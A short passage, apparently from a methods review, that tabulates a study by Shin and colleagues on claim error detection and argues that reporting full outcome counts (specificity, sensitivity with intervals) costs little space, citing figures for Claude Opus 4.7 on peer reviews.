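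| Shin and colleagues | 410 claims, after removing 84 | 65 | Five specialists in language and AI | Sensitivity, precision and F1 | Intervals that reflect the number of claims, results on the ambiguous claims |

Only Shin and colleagues report enough to recover the counts of the four outcomes, and their error rate of 16% is well above that of current models on everyday questions. Yet reporting these counts takes very little space. A reader can calculate a specificity of 99.7% and a sensitivity of 85% (interval 64% to 95%) from the four numbers that Lin and colleagues give for Claude Opus 4.7 on genuine peer reviews.
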